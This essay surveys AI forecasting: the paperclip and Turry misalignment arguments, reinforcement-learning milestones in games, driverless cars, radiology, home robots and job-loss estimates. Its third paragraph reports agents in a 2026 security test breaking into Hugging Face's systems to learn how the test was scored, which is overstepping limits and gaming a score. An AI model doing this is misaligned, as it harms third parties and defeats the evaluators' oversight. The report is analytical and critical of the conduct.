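Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Urban all feared that a very capable system would pursue its stated objective, with results its makers never intended. Bostrom's example was a machine told to make paperclips, which turns the Earth into paperclips. Urban's was Turry, a machine that a small company builds to practise handwriting. It kills everyone so that nobody can interfere. Both machines kill without malice, because people are in their way or made of useful material.

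Some critics think that language models have undermined this argument. They argue that a model asked to run a paperclip factory understands that its owner doesn't want to die, without being given a rule that says so. If the difficulty was conveying what people leave unsaid, training on human text seems to have overcome much of it. Defenders answer that Bostrom never assumed the machine would be stupid. He wrote that a superintelligent machine might know exactly what its programmers had meant and still follow the goal they had given it. The critics are right that current models usually interpret instructions sensibly, which many readers of the paperclip story would not have expected, but a system can interpret instructions correctly without always acting on that interpretation.

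During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. No one had asked them to do this, and such capable models very likely could have worked out that their developers would object. The agents put their score ahead of the test's purpose, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described. The incident was much less extreme than the Turry story, since people discovered what the agents had done and stopped them, and one incident can't show how often a more capable system would behave in the same way.

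## Reinforcement learning wins at games, 1992–2020

Reinforcement learning's best-known successes in these years were at games. Programs that learned by trial and error nearly matched the best backgammon players in the 1990s, beat the world's leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, and beat professionals at two complicated video games in 2019. In 2014, well-informed people expected the win at Go to take about ten more years. When it came early, journalists and governments began to expect rapid progress elsewhere too. Whether the wins justified those expectations depends on how the programs learned.

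### Q-learning

One of the basic methods is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his Cambridge doctoral thesis in 1989. The program keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each situation *s* and each action *a* it could take there. The number estimates how much reward the program will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After every step the program corrects its estimate:

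*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its highest estimate for any action there. The step size *α* determines how far the estimate moves. The discount *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose that a robot in a corridor can walk from square A to B and from B to C, and gets 10 points for reaching C. All its estimates start at 0, *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9. On the first trip, the step from A to B earns nothing and leads to a square where every estimate is 0, so its own estimate stays at 0. The step from B to C earns 10, and its estimate rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second trip, the step from A to B still earns nothing, but the best action at B is now worth 5. Its new estimate is

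0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

The estimate for the earlier move has begun to reflect the reward that move made possible. After enough trips, the estimates settle at 10 for the second step and 9 for the first. The robot also has to try random actions now and then, or it might never find the points.

A simple list of estimates is enough for a corridor, but backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so a program needs a way to judge positions it has never seen. A neural network can provide one.

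### TD-Gammon

At IBM, Gerald Tesauro trained a network to play backgammon by self-play, as Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. The program used temporal difference learning to estimate the likely result from each position, and chose the move that led to the position it rated highest. If it gave White a 55% chance of winning and then a 62% chance one move later, training raised the first estimate towards the second. In the simplest version, each weight *w* changes by

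Δ*w* = *α*(*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) × (the slope of *Y*ₜ with respect to *w*)

where *Y* is the estimate. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

TD-Gammon's network started with random weights and played both sides, so early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as an earlier program trained on expert games. When Tesauro added that program's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, TD-Gammon became much stronger. It lost to top players by 13 points over 51 games in 1991, by 7 points over 38 in 1992, and by 1 point over 40 in a later session. Experts began to learn from it and gave up an opening move that nearly all of them had used for thirty years.

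A few dozen games of backgammon can't measure skill precisely, because the dice add luck. In 1979 a program considerably weaker than TD-Gammon won a short match against the world champion. Still, the experts' move-by-move analysis of TD-Gammon's games agreed with the scores, and one of the world's ten best players thought it judged positions far better than he did.

Tesauro gave good reasons why this success might not spread. Dice pushed the program into varied positions. In a game without dice, such as Go, a program that played only itself might see a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. Outside games, programmers often could not simulate the whole task. A program that trades shares, for example, has only a fixed amount of market history to learn from. He recommended starting with tasks that a computer could simulate. Attempts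 to repeat his result in Go got no further than weak amateur play on small boards. Most of the famous successes of the next 25 years relied on simulation, so his advice held up very well.

### Atari

DeepMind, then a small London company, wanted to know what two decades of faster hardware would add to this approach. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced Q-learning's list of estimates with a deep network, called a deep Q-network or DQN. The network received the pixels of an Atari game and estimated the value of each joystick action. Successive screens look almost the same, and training on them in order can easily make a network unstable. The program therefore stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them. Q-learning can reuse old experience because its formula uses the value of the best next action, whichever action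 the program took next.

The first version of DQN played seven games and beat a human expert at three. In 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*, and DQN reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network each time, so the network trained on Breakout could not play Pong.

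DQN's deep network may have mattered less than it seemed. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, identified the assumptions about the screen built into DQN's design and put them into a much simpler system with no hidden layers, which performed about as well as DQN.

DQN also struggled in games where random play rarely earns a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. A program acting at random almost never does this, so DQN had no reward to learn from and scored zero. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got better results by starting practice from points saved in games played by humans. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57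 games in the standard set, but the slowest game to learn took the equivalent of decades of continuous play.

### Forecasts for Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. It is also hard to tell who is ahead, because a group of stones that seems to be surrounding another may itself be surrounded. Chess programs search many moves ahead and then add up the value of the pieces, but neither step worked in Go.

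From 2006, Go programs improved quickly by using Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program plays out many random games from each possible move (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, *Go-bot*, 2014). If move A leads to a win in 73% of them and move B in 54%, the program prefers A, and it examines the promising moves more deeply. By 2014 the best programs were strong amateurs and could beat a professional who gave them a four-stone start. Wei, in *Notch one more for computers*, took one of these handicap wins as proof that computers had overtaken people at Go, about two years before they did.

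Most forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected computers to take longer to master Go than they did. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had devised Monte Carlo tree search and written the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had been improving by about one amateur dan rank a year, and that if this continued they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". Schaeffer and his colleagues said only that programs would "eventually" equal the grandmasters.

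A few forecasts came much closer. Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go* quotes Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue, who lamented in 2007 that the best programs still lost to good players but expected Deep Blue's method, brute-force search, to produce a world-champion machine within ten years. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published in March 2016, reports two other forecasts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and expected superhuman play in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, a specialist in computer poker, said it would take five years at most.

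| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | A hundred years or more | At least eighty years too late |
| Hsu | 2007 | Within ten years, by brute force | Right on date, wrong on method |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Four years | About a year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | About eight years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About a decade, if the trend continued | About eight years too late |
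| Bowling | 2015 | Five years at most | Right |

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, in March 2016. DeepMind's paper said people had believed such a win was "at least a decade away", and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated the claim. The paper cites three works for this claim, but two of them date from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of "at least a decade" was correct. Bowling's forecast also deserves some caution, because Brundage published it only after the win over Fan Hui, when correct guesses were easier to remember.

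### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A "policy network" suggested moves, and a "value network" estimated who would win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training:

1. The policy network learned to predict the moves in 160,000 games between strong amateurs. It guessed correctly 57% of the time.
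2. A copy of it then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves from games it won more likely and the moves from games it lost less likely, a method called policy gradients. The copy went on to beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. The value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of self-play. When the team had used many positions from the same human game, the network had simply memorised the results.

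During a match, the program explored the tree of possible moves by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first was the move's average result so far. The second was a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has averaged 0.50 over nine tries and has a probability of 0.4. Its bonus is 0.4/10 = 0.04, for a total of 0.54. Move B has averaged 0.45 over one try and has a probability of 0.2. Its bonus is 0.2/2 = 0.10, for a total of 0.55, so the program tries B next. At the end of each line of play, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

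The policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than the stronger copy trained further by self-play, probably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in the formal games, though he won two of five faster informal ones. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1, and in 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

### Did extra computing explain the surprise?

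Brundage argued that the jump looked more sudden than it was, because DeepMind had used far more hardware, data and staff than anyone before. The Elo ratings in DeepMind's paper allow a rough check. A player rated 230 points higher than the opponent should win 79% of the time.

| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo without its networks | 48 processors | 1,457 |
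| AlphaGo, smallest full version | 48 processors, 1 graphics chip | About 2,200 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 8 graphics chips | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | 3,140 |

Extra computing explains much of the surprise, but only in combination with the new method. The strongest of these versions of AlphaGo was about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone and about 900 above the smallest full version of AlphaGo, so hardware seems to account for most of the gap with Crazy Stone. But without its networks, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone despite having more processors. The networks made the graphics chips useful, and the older programs could not have gained in the same way from adding them.

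The trend that Bostrom extended was real. One dan is worth about 230 rating points, and Brundage put Lee at about 3,500. At one dan a year, a program with Crazy Stone's 2015 rating would have reached Lee's level in about 2022. That projection assumed that small groups would keep doing the work. A few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people to the problem. Even Facebook's team of one or two people gained two or three dan in a few months by adding tree search to its neural network.

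Forecasters could have foreseen that a large company might speed up progress. About a year before AlphaGo's first win, a gathering of game AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could do so. Coulom and Bostrom knew the state of the programs well, but they did not account for the chance that a rich company would take an interest when they forecast their dates.

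### AlphaZero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to none. Two months later, AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. A single network gave both the move probabilities and the expected result. Searching ahead usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so training pushed the move probabilities towards the search's choice. Training also pushed the expected result towards the game's actual result. The improved network then made the next search better.

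AlphaZero's network started from random weights and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were playing games throughout. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and had to spend exactly a minute on each move. DeepMind responded with a fairer match of 1,000 games, published in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

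Self-play did leave some of the gaps Tesauro had feared. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, an open-source Go program trained much like AlphaZero. He slowly encircled one of its groups while playing distracting moves elsewhere, a plan any decent human player would notice. Another program had found the weakness by playing over a million games against KataGo.

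### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

After Go, companies turned to video games in which players act continuously and cannot see everything their opponents do. In April 2019 the program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also reports a public trial in which the program won 7,215 games and lost 42. Each game involves about 20,000 decisions, so wins come too rarely to teach a beginner much. The team therefore added small rewards for useful actions such as collecting gold, and choosing those rewards required a good deal of human knowledge about Dota.

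In January 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each, then lost to one of them when it had to move a camera around the map as people do. A later version, with a camera and a limit on its speed, ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server but below the very best professionals. A version trained only to imitate human games already ranked above 84% of players, so self-play accounted only for the improvement beyond that level.

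### What people concluded

The most widely read technical introduction, Karpathy's (2016) blog tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning: Pong from Pixels*, was unusually restrained. It showed readers how to train a small network to play Pong with 130 lines of code. The network learned by policy gradients, which AlphaGo had also used, and needed about 200,000 games. Karpathy thought that recent progress came less from new ideas than people supposed, and more from computing power, data and better tools. He called the method a brute-force solution, since it uses none of the knowledge a person brings to the game, such as that balls bounce and that the opponent wants to win. Scrambling the pixels in a fixed random pattern would leave a person lost but would not affect how well his network learned.

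He expected policy gradients to beat people easily at tasks with frequent rewards that call for fast reflexes and little long-term planning. He thought they would need far too much practice for most other problems. This described the Atari results well, though OpenAI Five later used policy gradients, with an enormous amount of practice, in a game that needs extensive planning.

Much of the press coverage of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol presented Go as a game of intuition, so AlphaGo's victory seemed to bring other intuitive work within reach. Commentators admired move 37 of the second game, which the policy network estimated a person would play about once in ten thousand times. AlphaGo chose the move because its search rated it highly, so the move is better evidence of calculation than of intuition. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*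 named ten-player poker as the last game in which people would stay ahead, at least for a while. Three years later, the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker.

Within days of Lee's defeat, South Korea announced that it would put about one trillion won ($860 million) into AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI in time, thanks to the "AlphaGo shock". In July 2017, two months after the match with Ke Jie, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials had started work on the plan before that match, so Ke's defeat can't have been the only cause. Both governments were right to expect AI to become economically important within a decade, but it did so mainly through language models, which the Go matches gave no reason to expect.

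### Why success at games was weak evidence

*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), which announced the win over Fan Hui, called games "a great testing ground" for flexible algorithms. Games are also unusually easy for a program to learn from. A computer can simulate a board game exactly and play it far faster than people can. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the result. The program can start again any number of times, and losing does no harm.

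These systems used all three advantages heavily.

| System | Practice | Restrictions or help |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | About 1.5 million games for the last version | A formula from the 1970s decided when to double the stakes |
| DQN | 38 days of play for each Atari game | The human tester played without sound |
| AlphaGo | 160,000 human games, over 30 million of self-play | Ordinary rules without a handicap |
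| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess | It knew the rules and used them to search ahead |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years of play | Both teams chose from 17 of over 100 characters; it read data from the game, not the screen |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Up to 200 years of play for each version | One map and one of three races; it saw all of the visible map at once |

The human player compared with DQN had practised each Atari game for about two hours. OpenAI Five was trained on about 20,000 times as much Dota as a professional with 20,000 hours of experience, which is a little over two years of continuous play.

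A program that learned to run a wheat farm the way these programs learned games would get only one harvest a year. It could not go back and try a different seed in the same spring, and a bad experiment might ruin the farmer. A simulated farm would help only as far as its weather, pests and soil behaved like real ones, and the program might learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The farmer would also have to specify how much profit would justify depleting a field. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned to predict the course of a game without being given the rules, but it still needed millions of games and an exact score.

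Before the Lee match, Brundage thought researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems, but that this was not much progress towards building general ones. In 2016, how hard people found a task was a poor guide to forecasting AI progress on it, since people find Go much harder than folding laundry. Whether a computer could simulate the task and score the result was a better guide. Reinforcement learning later worked well on programming and formal proofs, where a computer can run the tests or check the proof without human help.

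## Driverless cars, radiology, robots and jobs: forecasts of 2013–2018

After a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, companies and researchers expected machines to take over work that depends on sight, such as driving and reading X-rays, and many gave dates. These forecasts are harder to score than those about Go, which were settled once a program beat the champion. A car can drive itself across town in a demonstration and still not be ready for the public to use every day.

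### The carmakers' dates

Driverless cars did well in demonstrations long before the public could hail one. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, recalls a 1987 talk that showed one driving on a freeway near Munich. In 2012 he rode safely on a highway and back in a Google prototype. He thinks forecasters go wrong by assuming that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

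| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | The public could ride without a driver in part of Phoenix from 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several driverless models on sale by 2020 | None went on sale |
| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
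| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless within five years, and private cars nearly gone from big American cities by 2025 | Neither happened |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No Tesla did so by then |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022; GM closed it in 2024 |
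| Jaguar Land Rover, by 2017 | Fully autonomous cars by 2024 | It missed the date |

Brooks keeps a 2017 list of twenty such forecasts by executives. Eighteen had fallen due by the time of his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and he judged that none had come true, even late. By a looser standard, Google and GM each met their forecasts about three years late.

In October 2024 Musk expected Teslas to drive without supervision in Texas and California "next year". Brooks (2025) counted this as the eleventh year in a row that Musk had made such a promise for the following year. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, but with an employee in the front passenger seat. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, the company claimed nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, but its Bay Area cars still had safety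 drivers.

In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving. The September figure suggests that much of it was supervised. Tesla now says its customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its taxi zones, although some buyers expected a car they could send anywhere. It has also told owners of cars with one older type of computer that their hardware can't support unsupervised driving.

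Waymo, which began as Google's project, has come much closer. By December 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American markets, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). A 2016 forecast of driverless taxis in 15 cities by 2026 would have been right about the date, though many people at the time would have found it disappointingly late.

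The early forecasters also promised safety. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports the company's own figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, that distance would have produced about 1,020 such crashes instead of about 180, and chance can't explain a gap that large. The number of crashes expected over the distance matters more than Brooks's objection in 2025 that all autonomous cars together had covered less than 1% of the distance Americans drive in a day. At the American rate of roughly one death per 80 million miles, only three or four deaths would be expected, too few for a firm comparison.

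Driverless cars still can't handle some ordinary roads reliably. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and restarted them at the end of July. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market, as Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. A person who has learned what one set of construction cones means can understand most others.

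### "No earlier than"

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, a long list covering driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He used three labels. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by 2028, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050.

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event comes too soon, so it remains correct even if the event never happens. Only one of the eighteen entries in his table on cars has a "by" date. It predicts that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks this forecast is in grave danger of failing. The table is therefore almost entirely a list of things that would not happen soon, and it scores well whenever progress is slow for any reason. It was still useful in 2018,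 when carmakers were promising the same things for 2019 to 2021.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. He declared this correct in his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, eighteen months before the deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and could not see how it would reach fifty a year later. Waymo then reached fifteen markets. Some of these include more than one big city, as the San Francisco service extends to San Jose, but Waymo would still need to grow enormously in 2027 to prove him wrong.

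### Does Waymo count?

Brooks's most disputed prediction was that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted part of one major city, would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not count the prediction as a miss, and it was still open in his mid-2026 review.

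His main reason is that Waymo's cars rely on human help. Staff in a remote centre look at pictures from the car and advise it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Brooks says that in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean that the car needed no such help. To show why this matters, he cites a power cut that darkened much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many Waymos stopped at dead traffic lights and waited for a human to confirm that they could go. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked intersections.

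In his 2025 review, Brooks repeated reports that driverless cars needed remote help every one to two miles. Data from California's regulator suggest they need it much less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles long, so at the rate Brooks repeated it would have needed help two to four times. The regulator's data show about four stops per hundred rides. These data count only stops and may leave out advice to a moving car, so they don't fully refute the reports.

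Remote helpers don't steer or brake. Since 2021, the standard definitions of driving automation from the engineering society SAE have explicitly allowed a driverless car to receive remote advice. That edition came out three years after Brooks made his forecast, so it doesn't establish what he meant, but it does show that not all experts share his strict reading.

He also complains that the cars don't stop exactly where he wants. One night in 2026, a Waymo failed to drop him at his house even after he had spent more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support. This objection is fairer, because he had used the word "arbitrary". But his notes on the table defined the service as what Uber and ordinary taxis could already do, and Uber passengers sometimes have to walk half a block too.

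On balance, Brooks got the 2032 forecast wrong. A San Francisco taxi driver who read his list in 2018 would have expected at least fourteen years without competition from cars with nobody at the wheel, but it came after about six. Brooks also applies his rule unevenly. He agreed to count cars with remote helpers for the 50-city forecast, where he would be right either way, but not for the 2032 forecast, where counting them would make him wrong.

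His strictness would matter more to an investor than to a passenger. If one employee can help fifty cars, a taxi company saves most of the cost of its drivers, but if one can help only three, it saves much less. Waymo also needs people to clean and charge the cars, and it pays gig workers around $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger left open. In California, its cars drove nearly half their miles last summer without a passenger. These costs help explain why the service has spread much more slowly than the demonstrations led people to expect.

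### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

On narrow tasks, the evidence soon began to favour him. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its CheXNet network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But in 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia usually did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients. In 2020 a Google network produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers on mammograms than the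 doctors who had originally read them.

A Swedish trial with 80,000 women tested this kind of software in real use. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In one group of the trial, software estimated the risk and sent most of the scans to a single radiologist. Results published in 2023 showed that radiologists found 244 cancers in this group, compared with 203 in the group with standard double reading, and had 44% fewer readings to do. This is strong evidence that the software is useful, but it doesn't show that radiologists are unnecessary, because a radiologist still read every scan.

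Demand for radiologists grew after Hinton advised against training more of them. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* the same year that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic had grown by 55% since 2016.

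Part of the explanation is that radiologists do a lot besides reading images. Mousa cites a study in which reading took up only 36% of their time. They also choose scans, talk to other doctors and patients, and supervise procedures. If software did all the reading, a department with a fixed number of patients would still need 64% of its former radiologist hours. And the number of patients isn't fixed, because doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper.

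Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast about capability, since networks did match specialists at several reading tasks within five years, though not across the full range of what a radiologist sees. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which required him to be right about the whole job, the hospitals and the demand for scans over a career of thirty years or more. Training after medical school takes an American radiologist at least five years, so students who ignored him in 2016 qualified just as hospitals were struggling to fill posts.

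### Robots in the home

Household robots did worse than cars or radiology software. In 2014, the company behind Jibo, a talking tabletop machine, raised millions of dollars from the public for a "family robot" due at the end of 2015. Jibo reached customers in 2017, and the company had collapsed by 2019. Seven Dreamers, a Japanese firm, showed a laundry-folding cabinet in 2015 and went bankrupt in 2019 before putting it on general sale.

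Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose robots clean floors in tens of millions of homes. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold at an affordable price no earlier than 2035. By mid-2026 he had seen no such demonstration. He wrote that videos of humanoid robots at home use tidy film sets with wide paths and no people.

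Brooks declared two more forecasts correct ahead of time. He had predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028, and had given the same date for robots that could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door. He now thinks both are much further away. Brooks runs a company that makes a different kind of robot, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but nobody sells a machine that does either job.

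Brooks says his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because progress has been so slow. But slow progress can't endanger a forecast labeled "no earlier than 2030." He seems to think of these dates as rough estimates of when the robots will arrive, and by that reading he was too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about taxis. Neither counts as an error in the official scoring, the first because the label only rules out early arrival and the second because of how he defines "driverless."

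### What Brooks got wrong about conversation

Brooks's 2018 list also included a conversational agent that would keep track of long-term context and avoid obvious, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He thought deployment would be quick because millions of people already had smart speakers.

In January 2024 he gave himself half a point. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud and it didn't repeat itself, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he wrote, "I was too optimistic." He wanted something more like a person's memory of events, and a model that kept learning as it went along. Yet by 2025 ChatGPT could save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, which many readers of his forecast would have accepted as long-term context. He sets a high standard for what a machine must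 do, and here it turned a roughly correct forecast into a miss, so he can't simply be marking himself generously.

He judged another of his forecasts much more leniently. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He counts language models as this next big thing. They became famous at the right time, and the paper that introduced their network design came out in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models, and a year before he marked the forecast as correct, he had guessed it would be systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

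But language models are deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as the same sort of network with many more layers. In his 2018 list, he also forecast that by 2020 the press would run stories about the end of the deep learning era, and that investors would learn, in 2021 at the earliest, that they needed something more than deep learning applied to a new problem. Someone who took this as advice would have moved money and effort away from deep learning just before its greatest success. Brooks was right that something big would come and roughly when, but he was wrong about the method, and he now overlooks that error.

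Language models also fit poorly with his view of deployment. He says that software typically takes twenty years or more to scale up, yet hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots within about three years of ChatGPT's release. They already owned the phones and computers they needed, whereas each new driverless taxi requires a car, a place to charge it and often a regulator's permission. His twenty years may still prove right for reorganising companies around the software, which is a slower process.

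### Where the 47% came from

The most quoted forecast about jobs in these years was never quite a forecast. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American employment at high risk from computers. They reached the figure in four steps:

1. They took 702 occupations from a US government database that describes what each job requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they were confident that computers could do all its tasks, given enough data and the best equipment of the day, and a 0 if not.
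2. They chose nine job requirements that they thought would hold computers back. Three concerned dexterity and working in awkward spaces, two concerned creativity, and four concerned social skills such as persuasion and care.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations. It learned how the nine requirements went with the labels, and then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
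4. They added up everyone who worked in an occupation with a probability above 0.7. This came to 47% of employment.

The last step makes the number look more definite than it is, because an occupation at 0.71 contributes all its workers to the total and one at 0.69 contributes none. The probability is also the model's estimate of how likely it is that computers *could* do a job, not the share of workers who will lose theirs, which depends on wages, the price of machines, laws and what customers want.

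Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear, and that the period was unspecified. But they also wrote "perhaps a decade or two", so it is partly understandable that newspapers turned their work into a prediction that robots would take nearly half of all jobs by the early 2030s.

Critics objected more to treating whole occupations as automatable or not. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used surveys of what individual workers did. Two bookkeepers may do very different tasks, and many workers in "high-risk" occupations spent much of their time dealing with people. They estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Most of the difference between 47% and 9% comes from whether whole occupations or individual workers' tasks are assessed, so neither figure is a solid basis for a forecast.

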